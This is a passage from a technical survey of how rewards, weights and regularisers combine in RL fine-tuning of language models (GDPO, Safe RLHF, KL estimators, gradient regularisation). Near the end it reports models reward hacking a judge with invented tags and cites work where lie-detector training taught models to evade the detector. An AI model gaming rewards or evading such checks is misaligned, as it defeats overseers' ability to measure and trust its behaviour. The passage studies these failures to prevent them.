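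GDPO's denominators do not depend on the covariance between rewards, but correlation still changes the effect of its weights. If two normalised rewards have a correlation of 0.5 and weights of 1 and 0.3, the covariance between the summed advantage and the second reward is $0.3+0.5\times1=0.8$, so much of the pressure to increase the second reward comes from the weight on the first.

Olaleye and colleagues tried to remove this overlap by whitening, a linear transformation that makes the normalised rewards uncorrelated before adding them. But whitening can give a reward a negative effective weight. With two rewards of weights $a\ge b$, the second reward's effective weight is negative when their correlation exceeds $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$, which is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. In a mathematics experiment where the accuracy and format rewards had a correlation of about 0.98, their effective weights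 were 2.94 and −2.01, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. On tool calling with three or four rewards, whitening gave a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs, but slightly lower accuracy on held-out examples.

### GDPO's results on tool calling

In tool calling, a model writes structured requests to outside software. Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples, with four responses per prompt. A correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, and a format reward was 1 if the output had all its required parts in order and 0 otherwise. The table gives averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

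| Model and training | Average accuracy, % | Correct format, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

One remedy for reward collapse is to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so that reward totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of ±0.5 and totals of 0 and 2 give ±1. DeepSeek-V3.2 used this variant. When Liu and colleagues tested it, their model followed the required format less well after training than before, which they attribute to instability.

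The scales of the two rewards suggest a more specific cause. Suppose the four responses to a prompt are equally accurate and only one has the right format. That response's advantage is 1.5 with the division and 0.75 without. Now suppose all four have the same format, but one scores 3 on correctness and the others score −3. The best response's advantage is 1.5 with the division and 4.5 without. Removing the division therefore makes prompts that teach format count for one sixth as much as prompts that teach correctness.

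The difference in scale may also explain part of GDPO's advantage. In the plain sum, the correctness reward can vary six times as much as the format reward. GDPO puts them on the same scale, which amounts to giving format more weight. A GRPO run with the correctness reward divided by six would show how much of the gain comes from this change alone. The gain is not large. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a newer version of the benchmark, and GDPO scored 1.3 points higher than GRPO with the smaller model and 0.7 points lower with the larger one.

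### Accuracy against length in mathematics

Correctness and brevity compete in the mathematics experiments by Liu and colleagues, who trained three models on 40,000 competition problems with 16 responses per prompt. A response earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, followed by the share of responses over the limit.

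| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% over | 23.1%, 10.8% over | 29.4%, 6.5% over |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% over | 50.2%, 2.1% over | 53.1%, 0.2% over |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% over | 54.6%, 2.5% over | 56.9%, 0.1% over |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures with all three models. AIME has only 30 problems, so a gap of three points is about one problem, but the consistency of the results makes chance a less likely explanation. The results were closer on four easier problem sets, where GRPO was more accurate in several cases with the two larger models.

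Accuracy on AIME ended below its starting point in every run, although accuracy was one of the two rewards. With the smallest model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while the correctness reward fell. GDPO then recovered more of the lost accuracy, while GRPO's correctness reward began to fall again after 400 steps. Training on accuracy alone would have shown how much the length reward reduced accuracy in total.

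### Why lowering the length weight did little

If the length reward reduces accuracy too much, the natural response is to lower its weight. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. They repeated the sweep with a *gated* length reward, which a response earns only if it is both short and correct. The table gives accuracy on AIME and the share of responses over the length limit.

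| Length weight | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2%, 2.1% over | 53.1%, 0.2% over | 53.3%, 29.2% over | 57.7%, 12.3% over |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% over | 54.4%, 1.5% over | 55.5%, 38.3% over | 56.0%, 31.9% over |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% over | 53.8%, 0.8% over | 56.5%, 43.8% over | 57.7%, 32.1% over |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% over | 54.7%, 3.9% over | 56.8%, 51.2% over | 57.7%, 32.8% over |

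With the plain reward, halving the weight left the share of long responses almost unchanged, and going from 0.75 to 0.5 lowered it slightly. Only a weight of 0.25 visibly changed that share, and the model still kept more than 95% of its responses within the limit, compared with 14% before training. However, accuracy rose by about three points under GRPO as the weight fell.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to difficulty. Staying short is much easier to learn than solving competition problems, so the model learns it first, whatever the weights. GRPO's normalisation may explain why the weight does so little to prevent this. If all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong, their totals are $w$ for the short answers and 0 for the long ones, where $w$ is the length weight. GRPO divides each total's difference from the mean by the standard deviation of the totals. Both are proportional to $w$, so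 $w$ cancels, and the advantages are the same for a weight of 0.25 as for a weight of 1. The same happens when all 16 answers are correct, so the weight matters only on prompts with a mixture of correct and wrong answers.

In GDPO, the weight on the length reward does not cancel within a group. But when every answer to a problem is wrong, no other reward opposes the push toward shorter answers. A smaller weight slows that push without reversing it, and in a run of 500 steps the model still has time to learn to write shorter answers, which is easy. Once nearly every response is within the length limit, the length reward varies little, and changing its weight has little further effect.

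### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

The gated reward removes the length signal on problems where every answer is wrong, because all the responses then score zero. It also changes how correct and wrong answers rank. A plain sum with equal weights gives a short wrong answer the same score as a long correct one. The gated sum gives a wrong answer 0, a long correct answer 1 and a short correct answer $1+w$, so a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one for any positive $w$. The weight controls only how much shortness matters among correct answers.

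The gate made the sweep more predictable. Each reduction in the weight raised the share of long responses under both methods. Under GRPO the share rose smoothly, from 29.2% to 51.2%. Under GDPO nearly all of the increase came between weights of 1 and 0.75, and the last two reductions raised the share by less than one percentage point. Even with the gate, a developer could not have predicted the effect of a given weight without running the sweep.

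Gating also raised accuracy. With GDPO and a weight of 1, AIME accuracy was 57.7% with the gated reward, compared with 53.1% with the plain reward and 55.4% before training. However, gating increased the share of responses over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. Many of these are probably wrong answers, which the gated reward gives the model no incentive to shorten. With GRPO, the plain reward at a weight of 0.25 reached the same accuracy as the gated reward at a weight of 1 (53.3%), with only 4.9% of responses over the limit instead of 29.2%.

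The gate can also work in the opposite direction. Ye and colleagues give their reward for fluent language only if the caption's length is within a certain range of a reference caption's, so length adds no reward of its own. They chose this over a penalty proportional to length because the penalty could push captions toward the reference length too early in training, before the model had explored alternatives.

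A gated reward is usually positively correlated with the reward that controls it, since every response that earns the gated reward also earns the controlling one. This correlation is harmless in a plain sum but risky with whitening, which reverses rewards when they are too strongly correlated.

Liu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write code with a reward for the share of tests passed and a gated length reward, then added a third reward for code that runs without errors. Under GDPO, adding the third reward reduced errors on all four test sets. On CodeContests, the share of programs with errors fell from 13.2% to 2.5%. The share of tests passed also fell on every set, by between 0.2 and 3.3 points. Under GRPO, errors fell on every set too, but the share of tests passed rose on three of the four. With all three rewards, GDPO still had fewer errors and fewer overlong responses than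 GRPO, with about the same share of tests passed.

### Constraints in place of weights

Developers often know what level of a behaviour they would accept, but not what weight would produce it. The Safe RLHF method described earlier therefore adjusts the weight on harm during training to meet a limit that the developer sets. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, alternate between updating the model and updating this weight, the *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$. Write $J_C$ for the average harm score minus the limit. While $J_C$ is positive, $\lambda$ rises. Once it is negative, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness counts for more. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also accept images and trains in a similar way, gives the rule as

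$$\ln\lambda_{t+1}=\ln\lambda_t+\alpha\,\lambda_t\,J_C,$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate and a moving average of recent harm scores supplies the estimate of $J_C$. The method also divides the combined loss by $1+\lambda$, so a large multiplier changes the balance between the terms without enlarging the update.

The factor $\lambda_t$ on the right makes the rule react faster when $\lambda$ is large and slower when it is small. Suppose $\alpha=0.1$ and the model stays over the limit by 0.5. Starting from 1, $\lambda$ reaches about 16 after 20 steps and nearly 190 two steps later. Starting from 0.01, it needs about 2,000 steps to get back to 1. If a model is safe early in training, $\lambda$ can shrink so far that it responds too slowly when harm rises later. This may be relevant to Li and colleagues' experiment, in which Safe RLHF barely improved harmlessness. They suspected that the weight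 had soon fallen.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, and the share of responses that human raters judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The multiplier accounts for only part of this drop, because each round also used new preference data and newly trained reward models, and the later rounds added prompts from deliberate attacks. In a separate experiment that better isolates the multiplier's effect, they compared the first round with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced models, but these improved less than the Safe RLHF model, with GPT-4 as the judge.

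It is unclear why a changing weight beat all seven fixed weights. When the set of achievable outcomes is convex, the best policy under a constraint is also a best policy for a weighted sum with some fixed $\lambda$, so the algorithm only finds a weight that the developer could have set by hand. The advantage could come from a good weight between the seven, or from the path that training takes when the weight varies. A run with the weight fixed at the final value of $\lambda$ would help distinguish these explanations.

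The constraint also applies only to the average harm score. If 95 responses have harm scores of −1 and five have scores of 15, the average is −0.2, so the model satisfies a limit of zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) states that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy even the average constraint.

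Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) combine multipliers with GRPO in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They point out that adding the rewards and costs before normalising gives a cost with multiplier $\lambda_k$ an effective multiplier of $\lambda_k\sigma_k/\sigma_{\text{sum}}$ on its normalised advantage, where $\sigma_{\text{sum}}$ is the standard deviation of the total. The denominator depends on every multiplier, so raising one changes the effective values of all the others. They therefore normalise each component separately, as GDPO does, and apply the multipliers afterwards.

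They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with brevity as the main reward and constraints on correctness, format and whether the answer was a whole number. The table gives results for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Method | Average length, tokens | Correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO with fixed weights | 127 | 76.8 |
| Multipliers, normalising the sum | 120 | 73.1 |
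| Multipliers, normalising each component | 257 | 88.7 |
| PPO with multipliers | 328 | 89.1 |

GDPO kept shortening the answers well past the point where accuracy began to fall. A constraint on correctness is designed to prevent this, but it worked only with separate normalisation or with PPO, an older algorithm that estimates advantages with a second network instead of by comparing a group of answers. Better fixed weights might also have helped GDPO.

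### Fixed penalties

A fixed penalty, such as the one Pandit and colleagues place on harm above the limit, avoids the delays and swings of a multiplier. With $J_R$ for the average helpfulness reward, the direction of each update is

$$\nabla J_R-\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[J_C>0]\,\nabla J_C,$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 while average harm exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. Below the limit the model trains on helpfulness alone. Above it, the penalty applies at full strength from the first step, with no multiplier that must grow first.

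This works if $\lambda$ is larger than the amount of helpfulness the model can gain per extra unit of harm at the limit. Suppose that gain is three units. With $\lambda=4$, the penalty exceeds the gain, so the best policy stays at the limit. With $\lambda=2$, the gain exceeds the penalty, so the model goes over the limit until the gain per unit of harm falls to 2. Nobody knows this rate in advance, so the moderate weight that Pandit and colleagues use in practice still requires some tuning.

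Noise in the harm estimate also makes the switch unreliable. If true average harm is 0.01 below the limit and each batch's estimate has a standard error of 0.05, about 42% of batches will appear to be over the limit. On average, the penalty then acts like an ordinary weight of $0.42\lambda$, even though the model is within its limit. Human evaluators preferred Pandit and colleagues' model to others in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. That model used both the fixed penalty and a new harm classifier, so the result does not show which of the two made the difference.

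### Weights that change with the stage of training

The simplest way to vary a weight during training is on a fixed schedule. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues trained models to summarise an image as a list of facts and then answer a question from the list. The weight on the rewards for this second step rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a warm-up period, while the weight on the rewards for answering from the image falls from 1 to 0. This lets the model learn to write a usable list before training puts pressure on the list's length. But the schedule depends only on the number of steps, so the weight rises whether or not the model has learned the first skill. Once the original rewards reach zero weight, nothing in the objective directly maintains that skill.

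He and colleagues instead set the weights from the rewards in each batch. Their method, stage-aware weighting (SAW), calculates each reward's *coefficient of variation*, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean, and makes the weights proportional to it:

$$w_k=\frac{\sigma_k/\mu_k}{\sum_l \sigma_l/\mu_l}.$$

If a reward is either 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of responses earn a 1, the coefficient is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. This is 3 when 10% of responses succeed and 0.33 when 90% do. If two rewards with these success rates are combined, the harder one gets 90% of the weight. As the model improves on the harder reward, the weights become more equal without the developer changing anything.

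The reasoning is that small differences in a reward the model has almost finished learning are mostly noise. In one of the paper's examples for GDPO, differences of 0.05 in such a reward become normalised advantages of 1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 from a reward the model is still learning. SAW largely undoes this inflation. GDPO divides each reward by $\sigma_k$ and SAW multiplies it by $\sigma_k/\mu_k$, so if the spread within groups is similar to the spread across the batch, the effective weight is proportional to $1/\mu_k$. In the earlier group of 16, where GDPO gave length about twice the weight of accuracy, adding SAW would give accuracy about 1.9 times the weight of length.

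SAW slightly outperformed equal weights in all six of He and colleagues' comparisons. On tool calling, it raised overall accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. On summarisation, it raised the score out of 20 from 18.20 to 18.80 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO, as judged by a language model that had also supplied the training rewards. SAW added less than 3% to the time per training step. A method that sets weights from the gradients of each reward did about equally well but added about 160% to 190% to the step time.

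A reward that varies little can still be useful for training. If 99% of responses are safe, the safety reward's coefficient of variation is 0.10. Beside a helpfulness reward with a coefficient of 0.5, safety would get 17% of the weight. At 99.9% safe it would get only 6%, though the remaining failures may be the ones that matter most. Lu and Jiang's covariance-based method instead raises the weight of a reward whose covariance with the total is low. SAW raises the safety weight again if safety declines, to 40% at 90% safe, but only after failures have become more common.

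The coefficient also depends on where a reward's scale begins. SAW needs positive means, so He and colleagues first subtract each reward's lowest possible value. If a reward has a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 2 on a scale that starts at −3, its coefficient is 0.2. If the scale started at −10, the same scores would give a coefficient of 0.08, and the reward would have less than half as much influence relative to the others. Learned reward models often have no fixed minimum. For these, He and colleagues suggest subtracting the lowest score in the batch, but then a single unusually bad response could change the weights for that step.

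## Regularisers that lose or change their effect in combination

A regulariser can lose its effect when developers combine it with other terms, or even with a particular optimiser. The classic case is weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small to make the network less likely to fit noise in the training data. The traditional method adds an *L2 term*, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, to the loss. The term's gradient with respect to a parameter $\theta_i$ is $\lambda\theta_i$, so under plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the term shrinks every parameter by the same fraction, $\eta\lambda$, at each step.

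Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives, divides each parameter's update by $\sqrt{v_i}$, the typical size of its recent gradients. If the L2 term is part of the loss, Adam divides the decay as well. Leaving out momentum, the update is

$$-\,\eta\,\frac{g_i+\lambda\theta_i}{\sqrt{v_i}},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the rest of the loss. Suppose two parameters both equal 1, $\lambda$ is 0.001, and their loss gradients fluctuate around zero with typical sizes of 0.1 and 0.01. Adam shrinks the first by $0.01\eta$ per step and the second by about $0.1\eta$, so the parameter with the larger gradients decays ten times more slowly. If a parameter has no loss gradient at all, $\sqrt{v_i}$ is about $\lambda\theta_i$. The two cancel, and the parameter shrinks by $\eta$ per step whatever the value of $\lambda$. GRPO's normalisation cancels the length weight in the same way when every answer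 in a group is wrong.

AdamW (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2019) takes the L2 term out of the loss and subtracts $\eta\lambda\theta_i$ from each parameter directly, so all parameters decay at the same rate again. However, AdamW no longer minimises the sum of the original loss and the L2 term. It settles where $g_i=-\lambda\sqrt{v_i}\,\theta_i$, which is the optimum for an L2 term with a different coefficient for each parameter. Developers have accepted this change in the objective. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter language model whose weight decay also acts outside the loss. At its peak, the decay shrank the affected weights by about 0.018% per step, regardless of their gradients.

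### Two estimators of the KL penalty

The KL penalty can lose its effect completely if the code puts it in the wrong place. It is an average over every possible response, which nobody can compute exactly for a language model, so the code estimates it from the responses the policy samples. Write $\rho=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a sampled token. The two most common estimators are

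$$\text{K1}=-\log\rho,\qquad \text{K3}=\rho-1-\log\rho,$$

and the code adds up their values over the tokens of a response. Both have the right average, because $\rho$ averages 1 over the policy's own samples.

K3 is much less noisy than K1 while the policy is near the reference model. Suppose that in the two-response example, the policy gives A a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives each response 0.5. The true KL divergence is 0.020. K1 is 0.18 when the policy samples A and −0.22 when it samples B, so its standard deviation is ten times the true KL divergence. K3 is 0.016 for A and 0.027 for B.

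Training needs the gradient of the penalty as well as its value. For any estimate $k(y)$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k(y)]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla k(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[k(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The gradient of the expected KL estimate has two parts. The first comes from changes in the estimate for a given response, and the second from changes in how often the policy gives that response. Adding the estimate to the loss gives only the first part, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed. Subtracting it from the reward gives only the second. InstructGPT subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO normally adds the K3 estimate to the loss.

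### Why K1 in the loss restrains nothing

The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is simply $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. Its average over the policy's own responses is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla 1=0.$$

The gradient no longer depends on the reference model, so K1 in the loss cannot keep the policy close to that model, however large $\beta$ is. The whole gradient for K1 therefore comes from the second part, and putting K1 in the reward gives the correct penalty.

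*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) also derives the gradients for K3. In the loss, K3 gives the token-by-token gradient of a different quantity, the *forward* KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. The forward KL averages the log-ratio over the reference model's choices instead of the policy's, so it heavily penalises the policy for assigning low probability to tokens the reference model often chooses. In the reward, K3 gives the correct gradient minus the forward KL gradient.

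The table applies these results to the two-response example, in which A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0. The second column gives the gradient of the penalty with respect to the log-odds of A when A's probability is 0.9. A positive gradient means the penalty moves the policy back toward the reference. The last two columns give A's final probability when training starts from the reference.

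| Estimator and placement | Gradient at 0.9 | Final probability, $\beta=1$ | Final probability, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward (correct) | 0.198 | 0.731 | above 0.999 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.400 | 0.707 | 0.952 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.202 | 1 | 1 |

Subtracting the K3 estimate of KL divergence from the reward pushes the policy away from the reference, although the penalty is meant to keep them close. Suppose there are two possible outputs, A and B. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, while the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The K3 penalty is then 0.14 for A and 2.39 for B, so it makes B rarer still. As B becomes rarer, its penalty grows, reaching 45 when A has a probability of 0.99.

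Running the code on this example with $\beta=1$ exposes both useless configurations, but using K3 in the loss gives 0.71 instead of 0.73, a difference small enough to mistake for noise. Setting $\beta=0.1$ is a better test because response B should then have a probability of about 0.00005, and using K3 in the loss leaves it at 0.048, about a thousand times as high.

Adding the same estimate to both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the product rule, so either estimator gives the correct gradient. For K3 in the table, the terms are 0.400 and −0.202, which sum to 0.198.

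### The four configurations on real models

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They sampled five responses per prompt, always from the current policy, as assumed in the derivations.

Adding K1 to the loss should have the same effect as using no penalty, and in the stable runs it did. But training became unstable with Llama at every coefficient $\beta$ except 0.1, and with Qwen at some coefficients, including 1. Shah and colleagues suggest that the term adds noise to every update even though its average is zero. That noise grows in proportion to $\beta$, so it does not explain why Llama was unstable at 0.05 but not at 0.1, and chance probably also played a part.

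K3 in the reward made both models collapse, partly or completely, at every coefficient. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, and K1 in the reward gave the more accurate models. With Qwen and a coefficient of 0.05, its average advantage over K3 in the loss was 6.2% on two sets of mathematics problems and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. With Llama, the advantage was 15.9% in mathematics and 3.7% on the science questions. These gains are relative, so a 19.1% gain would raise a score of 40% to about 48%.

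Part of this advantage may arise because K1 in the reward restrains the policy less. Accuracy fell as $\beta$ rose under both configurations, and in the two-response example K3 in the loss holds the policy closer to the reference than K1 in the reward does at the same $\beta$. On Qwen, the forward KL divergence also stayed lower with K3 in the loss. A fairer comparison would use a separate $\beta$ for each configuration, chosen so that both models end equally far from the reference. In an experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of computer programs, Qwen3-4B did best with no penalty at all. Accuracy on the trained task is therefore a poor measure of whether a KL penalty works, because a weaker penalty can produce higher accuracy.

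The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the responses come from older versions of the policy. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, with $\beta=0.005$ and responses from policies up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but unstable with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward or no penalty.

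The proof that K1 in the loss has no average effect does not apply when the responses come from a recent earlier version of the policy, $\mu$. The average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is then the gradient of $-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, so lowering the loss pushes the current policy away from $\mu$. This may be why Shah and colleagues saw worse instability from K1 in the loss when the responses were out of date.

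### Disagreement about the right penalty

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, obtain the same gradients for K1 and K3 in the loss but instead recommend keeping the penalty there and correcting the estimator. One of their corrections multiplies K3 by $\pi_\theta/\mathrm{sg}(\pi_\theta)$, where sg treats its argument as a constant when gradients are computed. This factor always equals 1, so it doesn't change the estimate, but its gradient is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which supplies the product-rule term that was missing for each token.

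The corrected term still differs from K1 in the reward. K1 in the reward penalises each token for its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens, since an early choice affects what follows. The corrected term, which is in the loss, penalises each token only for its own log-ratio. If every token in a 1,000-token response has a log-ratio of 0.001, the first token's penalty is 1 with K1 in the reward and 0.001 with the corrected term. Shah and colleagues prefer K1 in the reward because only it gives the gradient of the objective as developers normally write it. Zhang and Ba report that using K1 in the reward does not help when models reason at length and the rewards are reliable.

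Shah and colleagues' comparison does not settle this, because K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss differ both in how they penalise tokens and in the direction of the divergence. Zhang and Ba's main results don't isolate the estimator's effect either, because their method also replaces the frozen reference model with a moving average of the policy's past parameters, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. With that method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, compared with 50.8% under ordinary GRPO.

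### An exploration bonus that a KL penalty cancels

One term can cancel another even when each is correct on its own. In one form of training from human preferences, developers repeatedly train a reward model on comparisons between responses, train the policy on that reward with a KL penalty, and sample new responses for people to compare. If the policy almost never gives the best response to a prompt, people don't get to compare that response with others, and the reward model never learns its value.

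Several researchers have tried to solve this with an *exploration bonus*, which makes the reward model optimistic about responses it knows little about. The reward model minimises

$$L_{\text{compare}}(r)\;-\;\kappa\,\max_{\pi}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

The first term is small when $r$ gives preferred responses higher scores than rejected ones. The second, with weight $\kappa$, favours reward models under which some policy could do very well. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that this bonus has no effect on the policy. (Wendi Li, the first author, is not the Li of GAPO.)

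The closed form derived earlier splits any reward into two terms. The first, $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, alone determines $\pi^*$, the best policy for that reward. The second, $\beta\log Z$, is the same for every response to a prompt. The comparison loss depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z$ cancels out of it. But the bonus is exactly $\beta\log Z$, so training can increase it by raising all the reward model's scores equally, which changes neither the comparisons nor the policy.

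In the two-response example with $\beta=1$, the bonus is 0.62. Raising the rewards from 1 and 0 to 11 and 10 increases the bonus to 10.62, but the best policy still gives A a probability of 0.73.

The exploration bonus does affect the policy if the regulariser uses the forward KL divergence or the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions, instead of the usual KL divergence. But the bonus is then largest when the policy equals the reference model, so it discourages exploration.

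Earlier methods avoided the cancellation because their code differed from this formula. SELM, for example, measures each reward relative to the average reward of the reference model's responses. Raising every reward equally then gains nothing, and the remaining bonus lowers the probability of responses that the reference model tends to give.

### The repaired bonus

Li and colleagues fix the formula by making the reward inside the bonus depend on the reference model as well. With the usual KL penalty, the simplest version of their bonus reduces to $-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\pi(y)]$, so raising a response's probability lowers the bonus in proportion to how likely the reference model is to give that response. If the reference model gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, the bonus pushes A's probability down nine times as hard as B's, and probability shifts toward B. In practice they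 apply the bonus only to responses that lost their comparison, to avoid making preferred responses less likely.

Two models were trained for three rounds, with a reward model in place of human judges. The table gives win rates, in percent, against the model before training. The last row gives the range over three versions of the repaired bonus.

| Bonus | Mistral, KL | Llama 3, KL | Mistral, Hellinger | Llama 3, Hellinger |
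|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 73.1 | 72.7 | 71.1 |
| Original formula | 78.4 | 73.1 | 71.5 | 68.2 |
| Repaired | 79.7–81.0 | 74.3–75.0 | 74.0–75.7 | 71.7–73.3 |

The first two rows agree exactly under the KL penalty because the substitution makes the two training losses identical. Under the Hellinger distance, the original bonus lowered the win rate of both models, as the theory predicts. Three earlier methods whose code departs from the formula, including SELM, beat training without a bonus in three of six comparisons under the KL penalty and lost in the other three.

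The repaired bonus gained a modest one to three points in these tests. It should help most where good responses are rare. To test this, Li and colleagues removed the mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts and trained on the 12,000 that remained. They counted a test problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct. The average over three test sets rose from 56.9% without a bonus to between 61.9% and 62.8% with one. On problems from the 2025 AIME competition, it rose from 23.2% to between 28.2% and 29.5%.

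The weight on the bonus, $\kappa$, has no natural scale. The three versions in the mathematics experiment used values of 50, 0.05 and 0.000005. Li and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the ratio of the weighted bonus to the main loss. Performance was stable when this ratio was between one in a million and one in a hundred. Larger bonuses interfered with learning the preferences, and smaller ones had no visible effect.

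### Gradient regularisation in place of a KL penalty

A regulariser can also affect whether another term works as intended. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that training with a lie detector could make models honest or teach them to evade the detector, depending on factors including the strength of the KL penalty and the detector's accuracy.

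Developers use a KL penalty partly to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits errors in its reward, but the penalty also limits what the policy can learn. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace it with a penalty on the length of the reward's own gradient. If $J(\theta)$ is the average reward, the new objective is

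$$J(\theta)-\gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2.$$

One argument for a gradient penalty is that errors in a reward often create sharp peaks, where a small change in the response, such as unusual formatting, changes the score a lot. Large gradients are a sign of such peaks, and penalising them steers training toward flatter regions.

Adding a KL penalty to the reward changes which policy is best, but adding gradient regularisation does not, because the gradient is zero at a maximum of $J$ and so the penalty is zero there too. Gradient regularisation instead affects which of several maxima the training run reaches.

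To apply the regulariser, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters a small distance $\varepsilon$ along it, computes the gradient again on the same sampled responses, and divides the difference between the two gradients by $\varepsilon$. In one set of experiments, this lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

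The table compares the methods on Qwen2.5 models. The first three rows give win rates on general instructions. GPT-4.1-Nano judged the responses, and the reward model was trained on its preferences. The other rows give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the correctness reward came from either a rule that checks the answer or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. All figures are percentages.

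| Task and model size | No regulariser | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics with rule, 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Mathematics with rule, 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Mathematics with judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
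| Mathematics with judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The effect was largest where the reward was easiest to exploit. Without a regulariser, models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented tags, and the larger model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. The gradient norm rose at about the time the hacking began. With the rule-based reward, which is harder to fool, the KL penalty lowered accuracy, but gradient regularisation still raised it by about three or four points.

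However, the KL penalty may have been at a disadvantage. Ackermann and colleagues placed it in the loss, and Shah and colleagues found that K3 placed there gave less accurate models than a correct penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tuned $\beta$ on instructions, but on GSM8K they used a single value and a lower learning rate than for gradient regularisation. They did not tune $\gamma$ on GSM8K either. Comparing gradient regularisation with a tuned K1 penalty in the reward would show how much of the gap remains.

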